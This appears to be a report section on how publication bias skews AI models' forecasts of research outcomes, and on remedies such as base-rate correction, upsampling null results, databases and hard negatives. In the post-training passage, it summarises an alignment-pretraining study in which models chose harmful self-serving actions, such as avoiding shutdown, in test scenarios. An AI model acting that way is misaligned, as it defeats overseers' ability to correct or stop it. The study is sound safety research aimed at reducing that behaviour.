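The formula is exact only if selection depends on the outcome alone. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines prior probability shift as a change in how common each class is while the likelihoods stay the same. Here, that means published successes must look just like unpublished ones, and the same must be true of nulls.

This assumption fails when the chance of publishing a null result depends on the topic. Suppose psychologists run 500 studies of depression treatments and 500 of first impressions, and each topic yields 220 successes and 280 null results. Journals publish every success. They also publish 140 of the null results about depression treatments, because doctors need to know what doesn't work, but only 5 of those about first impressions. A model that learned this literature perfectly would forecast a 61% chance of success for a study of a depression treatment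 and 98% for a study of first impressions, although the correct forecast for both is 44%.

Journals publish 145 of the 560 null results across the two topics, so a single correction for both multiplies the odds of success by about 0.26. This lowers the depression forecast from 61%, which was too high, to 29%, which is too low. It lowers the first-impressions forecast from 98% to 92%, which is still far too high. The model also continues to give first-impressions studies a higher chance of success, although the two topics have the same success rate. Correcting each topic separately would solve the problem, but it would require knowing how strong the filter was in each.

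Selection on effect size causes a similar problem. If intensive therapies have large effects and brief ones have small effects, journals that favour large effects will publish fewer of the brief therapies' successes, and a model will underrate brief therapies. It will also overestimate effect sizes. In the trial of 100 people with a true effect of 0.30 SD, only estimates above about 0.39 SD are significant in the expected direction, and those estimates average about 0.52 SD. A model that read only the significant trials would learn an effect more than 70% too large, and lowering the probability of success it predicts would not correct that estimate.

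Correcting the size estimates also requires assumptions. Many methods for combining studies assume that a study's size is unrelated to the true effect it measures. Bergman and Chowanajin found that larger trials tended to have smaller underlying effects, so this assumption may be false.

Novelty might matter too. A failure to replicate a famous finding is usually more newsworthy than a null result for an idea nobody has heard of. If the published nulls mostly concern famous claims, a model could learn to assign lower probabilities to those claims but not to new ones, which have been tested less.

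Some studies also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their results. Ecologist Jeremy Fox's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (Dynamic Ecology, 2026) describes Julia Koricheva's study of Finnish and Swedish doctoral theses. Non-significant results were no more common in the unpublished chapters than in the published ones, and the doctoral researchers mostly said they hadn't published because they lacked time or had changed research topic. If studies go missing at random, the published record can be very incomplete and still have the right base rate.

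Fox concludes that researchers shouldn't assume they know how unpublished studies differ from published ones. That is sensible advice where nobody has a full list of studies, but the TESS list shows that null results were less likely to be published.

The formula also assumes that the model fully absorbed the corpus rate. A model that absorbed only part of the skew would predict too many nulls after correction. A developer could instead use the model's own implied base rate, perhaps estimated from its average forecast over a representative set of published studies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested a similar substitution on text classifiers with artificially distorted probabilities. The implied rate worked at least as well as the true training rate, and better for some kinds of distortion.

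Even with the true base rates, the correction can leave large errors. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied it to systems that predict, partway through a task, whether an AI agent will succeed or fail. The correction reduced the overall calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for predictions of success. For three of the agents, one of the two gaps was still above 0.10, so different base rates explained only part of the miscalibration.

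### Why the target differs between fields

Many results can go unreported without null results being especially likely to go missing. In economics, *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses from 317 randomised trials registered with the American Economic Association between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years after registration, only 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results. Of those results, 64% were null, and the paper found little evidence that nulls were disproportionately missing.

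The team also ran an experiment in which they sent some of the trials' authors a report listing the registered hypotheses and the results the team had found, and asked them to correct it and fill in the gaps. This raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 6.2 percentage points. About 68% of the newly available results were null, close to the share among the results that were already public. If authors had mainly been holding back nulls, the share among the new results should have been much higher.

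This evidence is useful, but there isn't much of it. The team's slides list 221 newly available results from 27 studies. Only about 55 of these had been unavailable at the start, and they came from authors who were willing to help. More than half of the 221 were already public but hard to find, and the team had earlier judged the rest inconsistent with the registered hypotheses.

Some results are missing because they were never produced. Authors explained why results were missing for 653 hypotheses. For about half, the planned programme had failed or not gone ahead, or nobody had collected the data. For another 19%, the authors had data but blamed low power. A model trained to treat every missing result as a hidden null would be wrong about most of these cases.

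Some selection may still affect where results appear. In the top five economics journals, 51% of the available results were null, compared with 66% in other journals and 67% in working papers. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2025) interpreted a similar pattern across 230 studies as a sign of publication bias in an earlier talk, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics*, although the differences were small relative to their margins of error.

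These findings are consistent with the much stronger filter that Briggs and colleagues found in political science. The economics trials averaged 16 registered hypotheses each, so a paper could report a dozen null results and still lead with a significant one. Briggs and colleagues looked at abstracts, where such a paper might mention only the significant result.

The table shows how the correction would change a 90% forecast in different fields if the model had fully absorbed each field's published rate.

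| Population | Odds multiplier | A 90% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, main hypothesis of each study | 1/30 | 23% |
| Political science, whole studies | 1/10 to 1/100 | 47% to 8% |
| TESS survey experiments, whole studies | 0.38 | 77% |
| Registered economics trials, all hypotheses | About 1 | 90% |

In the economics trials, 36% of the available results were significant. If the missing results are similar, a corrected model should also predict 36%, and a model that had learned from all the available results would need no correction. Applying psychology's multiplier would lower that model's forecast from 36% to about 2%. A model trained mainly on economics abstracts might still be too optimistic, but many of the null results needed to correct it are already public in the papers' tables and appendices.

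The 36% is also a target only for predicting how often a result will be significant, not how often there is an effect. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues count any result with a p-value above 0.05 as null, so their 64% includes inconclusive results.

### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a single number for how far a scientific literature misleads the AI systems that learn from it. Chauhan calls this the null result gap:

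Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

Here "true" can also mean that the finding held up when someone repeated the study. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of published hypotheses as successful. Chauhan also assumes that 36% are true, because about 36% of the findings held up when a large project repeated 100 studies. The gap is therefore 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan estimates a gap of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and intends all three figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

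Despite its name, the gap doesn't measure missing null results, because both probabilities cover only published hypotheses. If every published success in a field is real and journals publish no nulls, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. If journals instead publish all 1,000 studies in a field, and authors present 350 hypotheses as successful when only 100 are true, the gap is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, even though no results are missing.

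The gap measures how many published claims are false or overstated. Selective publication is one cause, and Chauhan also lists small studies, flexible analysis and slow retractions. Chauhan describes the gap as a comparison with the underlying space of hypotheses, but the formula contains no such comparison. The psychology estimate also wrongly treats every failed replication as proof that the original finding was false.

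The gap could still help a model judge whether a published claim is true. The reference population for that question is published claims, and Chauhan's figures imply a target of 36% in psychology. The 44% from Registered Reports happens to be close, but it measures how often a new experiment supports its hypothesis.

Chauhan also argues that AI research systems could worsen the problem, and multiplies the gap by 1.4 for searching the literature, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review. For psychology the product is 1.22, larger than any possible gap, and Chauhan treats it as an index rather than a probability. The multipliers are rounded guesses based on research on other tasks. They illustrate how several small biases could compound, but nobody has measured them in a working system.

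The gap would also be a poor way to judge whether adding null results had corrected a training corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hypotheses, with 920 presented as successful and 360 actually true. If a developer adds 1,000 correctly reported nulls about other hypotheses, all of them false, the gap falls from 0.56 to 0.28. But the corpus still contains every false claim, and the model may still predict that they are true. To correct those predictions, the developer would need to add failed replications or other evidence about those particular claims.

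## Upsampling null results, and how few there are

Developers already upsample (repeat) scarce text they value, such as mathematics and code, so upsampling null results would need no new technique. But it would need many copies, and a model benefits from only a limited number of repeats of the same document.

### How extra copies change the training loss

In pretraining, the loss on a document measures how badly the model predicted its text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each successive fragment, added up over the document. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over the corpus. Upsampling multiplies the loss on chosen documents by a factor k, either directly or by putting k copies of each into the corpus. The two methods are roughly equivalent, but copies spread a document's influence over training, while weighting concentrates it at one point.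 Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, so anyone using copies has to add them afterward.

To see what copies do to a model's expectations, imagine study reports that look alike until the sentence that gives the result. A share p of them are null, and the model gives each one the same probability m of being null. With k copies of every null report, the average loss on those sentences is proportional to

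−kp log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m)

This is smallest when

m = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

which is the share of null reports among everything the model reads. Setting m equal to a target share t and solving for k gives

k = t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)]

Raising psychology's share of null results from the 4% in ordinary papers to the 56% in Registered Reports takes (0.56 × 0.96) / (0.04 × 0.44), or about 30 copies of each null. This reverses the publication filter by making each published null represent itself and about 29 others. If the starting share is 2%, close to the share of political science abstracts that report only nulls, reaching 56% takes about 62 copies. The TESS experiments, where the filter is weaker, would need fewer than three copies.

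| Copies of each null | Null share, starting from 4% | Null share, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 8% |
| 8 | 25% | 14% |
| 15 | 38% | 23% |
| 30 | 56% | 38% |
| 62 | 72% | 56% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of nulls to positives, so a developer could also drop some of the positive reports. With eight copies of each null, raising the share of nulls from 4% to 56% would mean discarding about three quarters of the positive reports, along with the accurate findings in them.

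Including k copies of every null result in the training data multiplies the odds of a null by k in every topic. The base-rate correction does the same after training, so both fail when the filter differs between topics. Correcting each topic separately would require the most copies in the topics with the most missing results, which have the fewest published nulls to copy. In the earlier example of two psychology topics, it would take 2 copies of each of the 140 published nulls about depression treatments and 56 copies of each of the five about first impressions.

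For this reason, new documents are better than copies. Thirty papers with different null results raise the share of null results as much as thirty copies of one such paper, but they also cover thirty questions, which gives the model a chance to learn what kinds of study tend to find nothing.

### How often a model can reread the same text

The best-known guidance on repetition comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models on several passes through a whole corpus. In the summary by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, about four passes did negligible harm compared with fresh text, further passes brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at about 40. The 2023 formula treats r passes through a text as equivalent to a single pass through a larger amount of fresh text, larger by a factor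 of

1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

where R is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. However large r becomes, the factor can't exceed 1 + R, a ceiling that *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) spells out. If R were 15, for instance, 30 passes would be worth about 14 times the original text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times.

Later work suggests that this formula overstates the benefit of repeating data, because performance can get worse instead of levelling off. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss began to rise once the researchers repeated a target domain too many times. Each extra pass over the data does more damage than the one before, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

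When repetition starts to hurt depends on the text, the size of the model and the rest of the training data. Sedova and colleagues mixed scarce text, such as German or scientific papers, with plentiful web text in more than 2,000 training runs. The fresh web text delayed overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) used a similar design with 100 million tokens (fragments of text, usually a word or part of one) from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four kinds of text, including medical text, within a larger body of web text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) repeated all of the training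 data. The table gives the number of passes that produced the lowest loss on new text of the same kind, with model size in parameters (weights).

| Study | Repeated text | Model size | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | Scarce text mixed with web text | 101 to 805 million | Up to 15–20 |
| Wang and Kanamori | PubMed | 200 million | 11 |
| Wang and Kanamori | PubMed | 520 million | 8 |
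| Li and colleagues | Medical text | Several sizes | 3–4 |
| Chai and Xiong | Whole corpus | 127 million | About 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | Whole corpus | 2 billion | About 4 |

None of these comes near 30. In two of the studies, the best number falls as models grow. Li and colleagues found that it rises slightly, but they increased the training text, including the scarce text, in step with model size. The stock of null results doesn't grow when a developer builds a larger model, so the falling trend is probably the better guide. Most models in these experiments are also hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones in use.

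Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026) tested something closer to upsampling. They kept 90% of the training text fresh, filled the other 10% with repeated documents, and varied only how many times each of those documents appeared. The model's general performance suffered most at an intermediate number of copies. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set thousands of times did less harm. A model with 344 million parameters did worst at about 155 copies, where it performed no better than one trained without repeats on two thirds of the computing power.

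As models grow, the most harmful number of copies falls almost in proportion. Extending the fitted curve puts it near 30, the number psychology needs, for a model with about 2 billion parameters, though Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the curve for exact predictions at large sizes. The damage should also be smaller than in the experiment, because null results would take up much less than 10% of a corpus. If study reports made up 2% of the text and 4% of them were null, 30 copies would bring the nulls to about 2.4% of the total.

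Chai and Xiong found that repeating one block of text several times before moving on to the next did more harm than spreading the repeats out. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss, and a strong correction built from a small set of null results has to concentrate them.

These studies all measured how well a model predicts text, but upsampling nulls is meant to change how often the model predicts a null result for a study it hasn't seen. A model could get slightly worse at predicting biomedical prose while its predictions of study results improved, so the best number of passes in these studies, 8 or 15, isn't strictly a limit on upsampling.

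Memorisation may be a harder limit. The derivation of k assumed that the model gives every study the same probability of being null. But a model that has memorised a paper can predict its null result from the title with near certainty and still predict success for all other studies. Once the model predicts the paper perfectly, its loss on that paper is close to zero, and further copies hardly change the model. Thirty copies could therefore change a model's forecasts for unfamiliar studies much less than the formula implies. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that larger models memorise text after fewer repeats. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which models trained on text with duplicates produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on the same text without duplicates.

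Developers can suppress some memorization of repeated text. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models in *Apertus* (2025) could not reproduce passages word for word, even when the passages had appeared up to 128 times in training, because the training procedure left some tokens out of the loss. This may not stop a model from memorizing a particular study's result, and that kind of memorization would defeat upsampling.

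Repetition seems to be less of a problem in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models learned more from repeated passes through a set of long worked solutions than the pretraining results would suggest. But worked solutions teach a method, so the same may not hold for a set of study results.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

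Even if a correction in pretraining produces better-balanced forecasts, post-training could undo it. Post-training removed most null hypotheses from two of the models discussed earlier. However, two controlled experiments with text about AI safety show that a small share of pretraining documents can have a lasting effect.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training material about AI systems. They gave each model short scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that serves its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. The standard model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about AIs behaving well, about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. On a separate set of scenarios that none of the added documents covered, the rate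 fell from 40% to 6%. After both models went through identical post-training and were given a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the standard model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

Tice and colleagues call this upsampling, but they used language models to write new documents rather than copying existing ones, with about 2,800 different documents for each scenario in the main set. So the experiment supports adding many varied documents, and null results lack both the number and the variety. It also shows that the effects of adding documents can be hard to predict. Documents about AIs behaving badly raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, yet after post-training that model behaved better than the standard one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

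Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, repeated some of their training text. They took a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and varied the final 500 million tokens of its training. One version trained on web text, and another trained on 219 million tokens of safety text, which it went through about 2.3 times. After further training on the same example answers, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Another round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, cut the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web version and by 24 in the safety version.

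The safety text gave this protection only when it came last in pretraining. Tice and colleagues also got most of their effect by adding documents only in the final 1% of training. After post-training, that model made harmful choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout. Null results would probably also help most late in pretraining, and adding them then would let a developer try several mixtures without restarting pretraining each time.

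But the protection nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the text the model had already read. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, even 1% would be 40 billion tokens of null results.

Neither experiment measured forecasts. Choosing the acceptable action is also easier to learn than giving a sensible probability, because a model can get a perfect score by always choosing that action, whereas always predicting a null result would only replace one bias with another.

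### Where the null results are

Few papers have a null main result, but there are many individual null findings. The table gives rough counts from studies discussed earlier. These counts cover samples of the literature, so they are a better guide to the yield of each kind of source than to its total size.

| Counted by | Records | Null results |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 71 Registered Reports in psychology | About 40 |
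| Tyner and colleagues | Replications of findings from 164 papers | About 66 |
| Franco and colleagues | 221 TESS survey experiments | 48, only 10 of them published |
| Briggs and colleagues | 39,820 statistical articles in political science | About 680 abstracts with only null results |
| Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues | 5,057 registered hypotheses in economics | About 1,360 public null results |
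| Žanko and Culina | 359 ecology papers | More than 13,000 non-significant results |
| Bao and colleagues | Nearly 39 million abstracts in medicine and social science | Nearly 10 million abstracts with a statement of no effect or difference |

Only four of the 359 ecology papers lacked a significant result, so a developer who duplicated only those four would miss nearly all of the 13,000 non-significant results.

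Many results like these sit in tables and appendices, often behind a paywall. A table row may give only a variable's name, an estimate and a standard error. A developer with access to the full text could use a program to turn each row into a sentence giving the hypothesis, the estimate and its margin of error. This would supply new documents and reduce the need to repeat existing ones. The program would make mistakes, and many rows would concern minor outcomes that nobody expected to change.

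In one experiment, Sedova and colleagues compared training on the top 1% of web documents by quality, repeated many times, with training on the top 10%, repeated less. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the narrower set and 2.33 with the broader one. By analogy, a developer might do better to include secondary outcomes and mixed results than to repeat a few ideal null results. The analogy is loose, because a mediocre web page still contains ordinary language, whereas a badly run study can be wrong about the world.

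The ten million abstracts also need careful sorting, because a statement that two groups of patients did not differ in age has no bearing on how often hypotheses fail. At about 300 tokens each, the abstracts total only 3 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 4-trillion-token corpus.

Trial registries are the easiest source for a program to read because they keep hypotheses and outcomes in separate fields. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, also holds results for many completed trials. But other registries mainly store plans, and the team that followed up the economics trials had to search papers for results.

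Registered Reports and replications offer the most trustworthy null results, because the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and usually recruited large samples. But there are few of them, and they disproportionately cover psychology and claims that somebody already doubted. Chauhan mentions an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, which succeeded with only 11. This shows how many failures an organised effort can find in a field that rarely reports them.

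Journals that specialise in null results depend on authors to write them up, and most null results from TESS were never written up. Doctoral theses avoid this problem, because students have to report their work whether or not a journal will publish it. Theses may not raise the share of null results much, though, since Koricheva found no excess of non-significant results in their unpublished chapters.

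Laboratory notebooks may be the richest source of null results and the hardest to use. Cole (2026) points out in *Data-Driven Materials Science for Energy-Sustainable Applications* that they record negative results along with positive ones. Software can now read even hand-drawn molecules. But most notebooks are private, and researchers wrote them for their own use. A note that a reaction gave no product is useless to a model without the temperature, the reagents and the amounts.

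Existing databases don't fill the gap in materials science. Cole describes the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million crystal structures after decades of manual data entry. It only includes substances that formed crystals, so it leaves out every failed attempt to make one. Research on lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry the genetic material in some vaccines, has a similar shortage of null results. In *Lipid Nanoparticles for Gene Therapy*, Milić, Savić and colleagues (2026) conclude that scattered data biased towards certain outcomes limits machine learning accuracy in this field more than the choice of algorithm does.

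Null results are therefore best covered in fields with registries, replication projects and a habit of reporting every estimate, which tend to be the fields that have already worked to reduce their publication bias. A developer who upsampled all the available null results would mainly correct the model in the fields that least need it, and might teach it that economics experiments often fail while chemistry experiments nearly always work.

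### Which null results deserve the copies

Lee distinguishes three types of result. Type A failures come from flawed methods, such as the wrong statistical test, too small a sample or no control for an obvious alternative explanation. Type B results are null results from sound methods, and Type C cases are ambiguous. Lee considers Type B results almost always worth publishing, and Type A results worth publishing only when the mistake is common enough that others could learn from it.

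Upsampling makes this distinction more important, because copies exaggerate how much evidence there is. In the earlier example, one null result from a trial of 100 people lowered the probability of an effect from 50% to 42%. Thirty such independent results would lower it to about 0.004%. A model trained on thirty copies of one paper can't reliably distinguish them from thirty separate studies, so it could assign almost no probability to a treatment working because of one weak trial.

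Restricting the copies to Type B results would avoid that, but only about 170 of the 39,820 political science abstracts claim to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If such results had to make up a third of the abstracts the model is trained on, the share of all-null studies that Briggs and colleagues' calculation predicts, each would need almost 120 copies.

The right choice also depends on what the model is supposed to predict. A model that forecasts whether a study will find a significant result should also learn from small and poorly run studies, roughly in proportion to how often people run them. A model that judges whether an effect exists should give those studies little weight. A single set of copies can't serve both purposes unless the text states the sample size and margin of error clearly enough for the model to tell the cases apart.

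Lee hasn't tested whether different readers would sort the same failures the same way, and Type C may be very large. Margins of error would settle many cases without a judgement about types. But they can't reveal a contaminated sample or a broken instrument, so some judgement would still be needed.

### Learning from a denial

A null result usually appears in training data as a negated sentence, such as "the drug did not reduce blood pressure". That sentence mentions the drug and lower blood pressure together, just as a positive finding would. If a model mainly learns which words go together, training it on thirty copies could strengthen the association that the study failed to find.

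There is some reason to worry that language models handle negation poorly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models pairs of prompts that differed only in a word like "not". For example, one prompt asked for an animal that is an amphibian and the other for an animal that is not. The models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one for 92% to 97% of positive prompts, but for only 45% to 58% of negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. One error was calling a bird an animal that cannot fly.

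Adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but too weakly to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced this failure to components in the later layers that promote words associated with the topic, whether or not the sentence negates it. When they switched those components off, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These shortcuts arise during pretraining, when upsampling would normally take place.

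The experiment tested how models read a negation in a prompt, which is a different process from learning from denials in training. The prompts also ended just before the word the model had to supply, which makes the influence of word associations unusually strong. The models were fairly small, and the leading models in use probably handle simple negations better.

The danger is also greater when a model has to learn a specific null result than when it has to learn that studies often find nothing. For the general lesson, it only has to raise the probability of "no" after "The treatment had", and repetition trains it to do that. To learn that a particular drug does not lower blood pressure, it has to link the null result to both that drug and blood pressure, then recall it later, perhaps in answer to a question worded quite differently. Upsampling might therefore correct a model's general expectations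 while leaving it confused about individual claims.

Developers could reduce the risk by stating nulls as positive facts, such as "average blood pressure was 141 in the treated group and 141 in the placebo group". Zhou and colleagues found that when models handle a negation correctly, they do so mostly by building a representation of what is the case, and to a lesser extent by suppressing the idea that the sentence denies. A sentence that states what is the case might save models from having to infer it. Rewriting every null this way takes little work, and it would be simple to compare the two wordings by training small models on each.

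### Databases and disclosure

Chauhan proposes a public database of null results that AI systems could train on and search. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with its confidence interval (the plausible range around the estimate), a link to any preregistration, and the origin of the data. The confidence interval would usually let a developer tell informative nulls from inconclusive ones. The entries have no field for why an experiment failed, which Lee's classification requires and which a chemist or biologist would probably want first.

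Such a database could help most with specific claims that have already failed. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A search of the older literature turns up the original finding, many supportive follow-up experiments and several reviews. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for the theory, but it is one paper against many. A system that missed it could propose a programme of ego-depletion research with correct references for every sentence. A database entry linking the replication to the claim would be easier to find, and would help more than extra copies of unrelated null results.

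Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to ask for a "training corpus card" with any research produced by an AI system. The card would list the system's sources, its cutoff date, how it treats retracted papers, and whether its own output could return to the corpus. It would also list null-result coverage, the share of indexed empirical claims with a null, negative, failed or contradicted outcome. A made-up card for a chemistry system lists this coverage as 8%.

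That number would be hard to interpret alone. In the registered economics trials, where 64% of the available results were null, 8% would be far too low. In a field that tests only hypotheses that are almost certain to be true, it might be about right. The figure also combines all of Lee's types, so a developer could raise it by adding thousands of worthless failures. And it counts what is in the corpus, not how often the model was trained on it, so two models with the same card could have been trained on very different proportions of nulls. A card would be more useful if it gave coverage by field, the number of copies, and an estimate of the true null rate, though few developers could provide that estimate today.

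Lee supports publishing failures but warns that an "uncurated flood of low-effort failure reports" might be worse than the present silence. A beginner's failed first attempt is weak evidence about nature, and language models make it easy to produce such reports by the thousand. Each field would have to set its own standard for which failures are worth recording. Lee adds that researchers won't contribute unless the people who hire and promote them give them credit for it.

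If the form were short, researchers might submit some of the null results that those in TESS thought too hard to publish, since filling in half a dozen fields takes much less time than writing a paper. The database could also include weak studies, as long as every entry recorded its sample size and margin of error. Developers could then decide which entries to train on and how many copies of each to make.

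## Synthetic counterexamples and deliberately generated failures

Most fields have too few null results to copy into training data, so a developer might try to produce more. The cheapest way is to have a language model write reports of invented studies that found nothing. A developer can also derive failures from a rule, for example by labelling a chemical reaction a failure because no chemist has reported it. The most expensive way is to run large numbers of experiments and keep the ones that fail. Only the first two methods produce synthetic counterexamples, because the failed experiments are real results.

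| Kind of failure | What it can teach | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented null | That studies often find nothing | It may deny a real effect |
| Derived from a rule | Where the rule separates success from failure | Every exception to the rule becomes a false failure |
| Real failure | Which attempts fail, including ones nobody expected to | Botched experiments, and a failure rate that depends on what people chose to run |

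### Hard negatives in chemistry

Reaction databases contain few real failures, so chemists have long used rules to generate them. *Judging Chemical Reaction Practicality From Positive Sample only Learning* (2019) started from published reactions and used chemical rules to list other reactions that might make the same products. It removed any that appeared among 20 million known reactions, labelled the rest failures, and kept 100,000 of them. This assumes that somebody would probably have reported a reaction if it worked, but a reaction can also be missing because nobody has tried it.

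Some negative examples teach a model much more than others. If a model gives a wrong answer the probability p, its loss on that answer is −log(1 − p). The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's score, the log odds, is p, so training pushes the score down in proportion to p. Training therefore pushes 400 times harder on a near miss that the model rates at 40% than on a random wrong answer that it rates at 0.1%. Training on such near misses is called hard negative sampling.

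Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, used hard negatives to help predict the reagents and solvents for a reaction. Their first model gives a probability to each of 1,320 reagents and 87 solvents. Any chemical that scores above 0.1 but doesn't appear in the database for that reaction becomes a hard negative. A second model then learns to rank recipes containing these chemicals below the recorded ones. For 73% of test reactions, the system's top ten suggestions included a recipe that exactly matched the database.

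Hard negatives are also the most likely to be mislabelled, because a chemical that looks suitable often works. For one test reaction, the database listed magnesium bromide in dichloromethane, with a 97% yield. The system's second suggestion was a different reagent and solvent, which the original paper had reported with an 87% yield but the database didn't list. The database usually keeps only the best recipe from each paper. If this reaction had been in the training set, Chen and Li's rule would have labelled the recipe with the 87% yield as a failure.

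Search engines have the same problem, since developers train them on passages that supposedly don't answer a query. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find hard negatives that were in fact relevant and relabelled them. This raised retrieval scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on one standard benchmark and by 1.7 to 1.8 on another. Dropping 8 of their 15 training datasets also raised the score, by 1.0 point. *ARHN* (2026) explains that mislabelled negatives give a model conflicting training signals and push it away from relevant text.

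### Treating unreported reactions as unlabelled

A more cautious approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, is to treat unreported reactions as unlabelled and infer which of them are failures. Florian Boser and colleagues at the University of Münster applied it to chemical yields in *Positivity is All You Need (PAYN)* (2025) and published the full results as *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026).

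Chemistry models predict results much less accurately when failures are missing from their training data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes 2022 experiments in which chemists gave a training set the same excess of successes as the published literature. The correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the drop was larger for smaller training sets.

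PAYN finds likely failures by planting "spies":

1. It hides a random sample of the known successes among the unlabelled reactions.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the remaining known successes from the unlabelled pool.
3. It checks what scores the spies get, and sets a threshold that nearly all of them pass.
4. It labels unlabelled reactions below the threshold as failures and discards the rest of the pool.

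The method depends on the assumption that every successful reaction has the same chance, c, of being reported. Then

P(reported) = c × P(success)

so a classifier that ranks reactions by their chance of being reported also ranks them by their chance of working. If chemists report half of all successes, a reaction with a 30% chance of appearing in the literature has a 60% chance of working.

Suppose instead that chemists report 80% of successes with familiar ingredients and 20% with unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar reaction with a 60% chance of working has only a 12% chance of being reported, while a familiar one with a 20% chance of working has a 16% chance. The classifier would rank the two in the wrong order and might label the more promising one a failure. Boser and colleagues acknowledge that chemists favour familiar ingredients.

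The researchers tested how well PAYN could infer failed reactions on four sets with known yields, after hiding the failures and some of the successes. They counted a yield above 20% as a success. On one set of 3,955 reactions, 91% of the failures PAYN inferred were real, and it found 66% of the hidden failures. They then trained a separate model to predict yields. Its average error was 11.1 percentage points when trained only on successes, 6.8 when they added the inferred failures, and 4.0 when trained on all the results. Adding the inferred failures therefore closed 61% of the gap in error between training only on successes and training on all the results. It closed 47% and 33% of the gap on two other sets, and 75% on a set of 11,328 reactions that chemists had chosen to be as varied as possible.

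These are good results, but the test was easier than real use. Boser and colleagues chose which successes to reveal at random, which guaranteed that the assumption about reporting was true. Their unlabelled pool also consisted of reactions that chemists had thought worth running. In practice, the pool would be the vast number of unreported reactions. Most of those would fail, so PAYN's labels might be even more accurate, but many would be obvious failures that teach a model little.

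PAYN also relies on similar reactions having similar yields, and on a classifier that compares molecular structures. Scientific hypotheses written in words have no equally good measure of similarity. Two drug trials that differ only in dose can have opposite results.

### Learning from wrong answers

Language models can also learn a surprising amount from wrong answers. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on school science questions, one on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones. They scored each possible answer by how much more likely the first copy found it than the second:

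score = log-likelihood from the correct-answer copy − log-likelihood from the wrong-answer copy

In one question about which substance is a compound, the right answer is table salt and a tempting wrong answer is salt water. Suppose the correct-answer copy gives log-likelihoods of −1.0 to table salt and −0.9 to salt water, so it would choose wrongly on its own. If the wrong-answer copy gives −1.6 and −0.8, subtracting these values from the first copy's gives scores of +0.6 for table salt and −0.1 for salt water, so the combined model chooses table salt.

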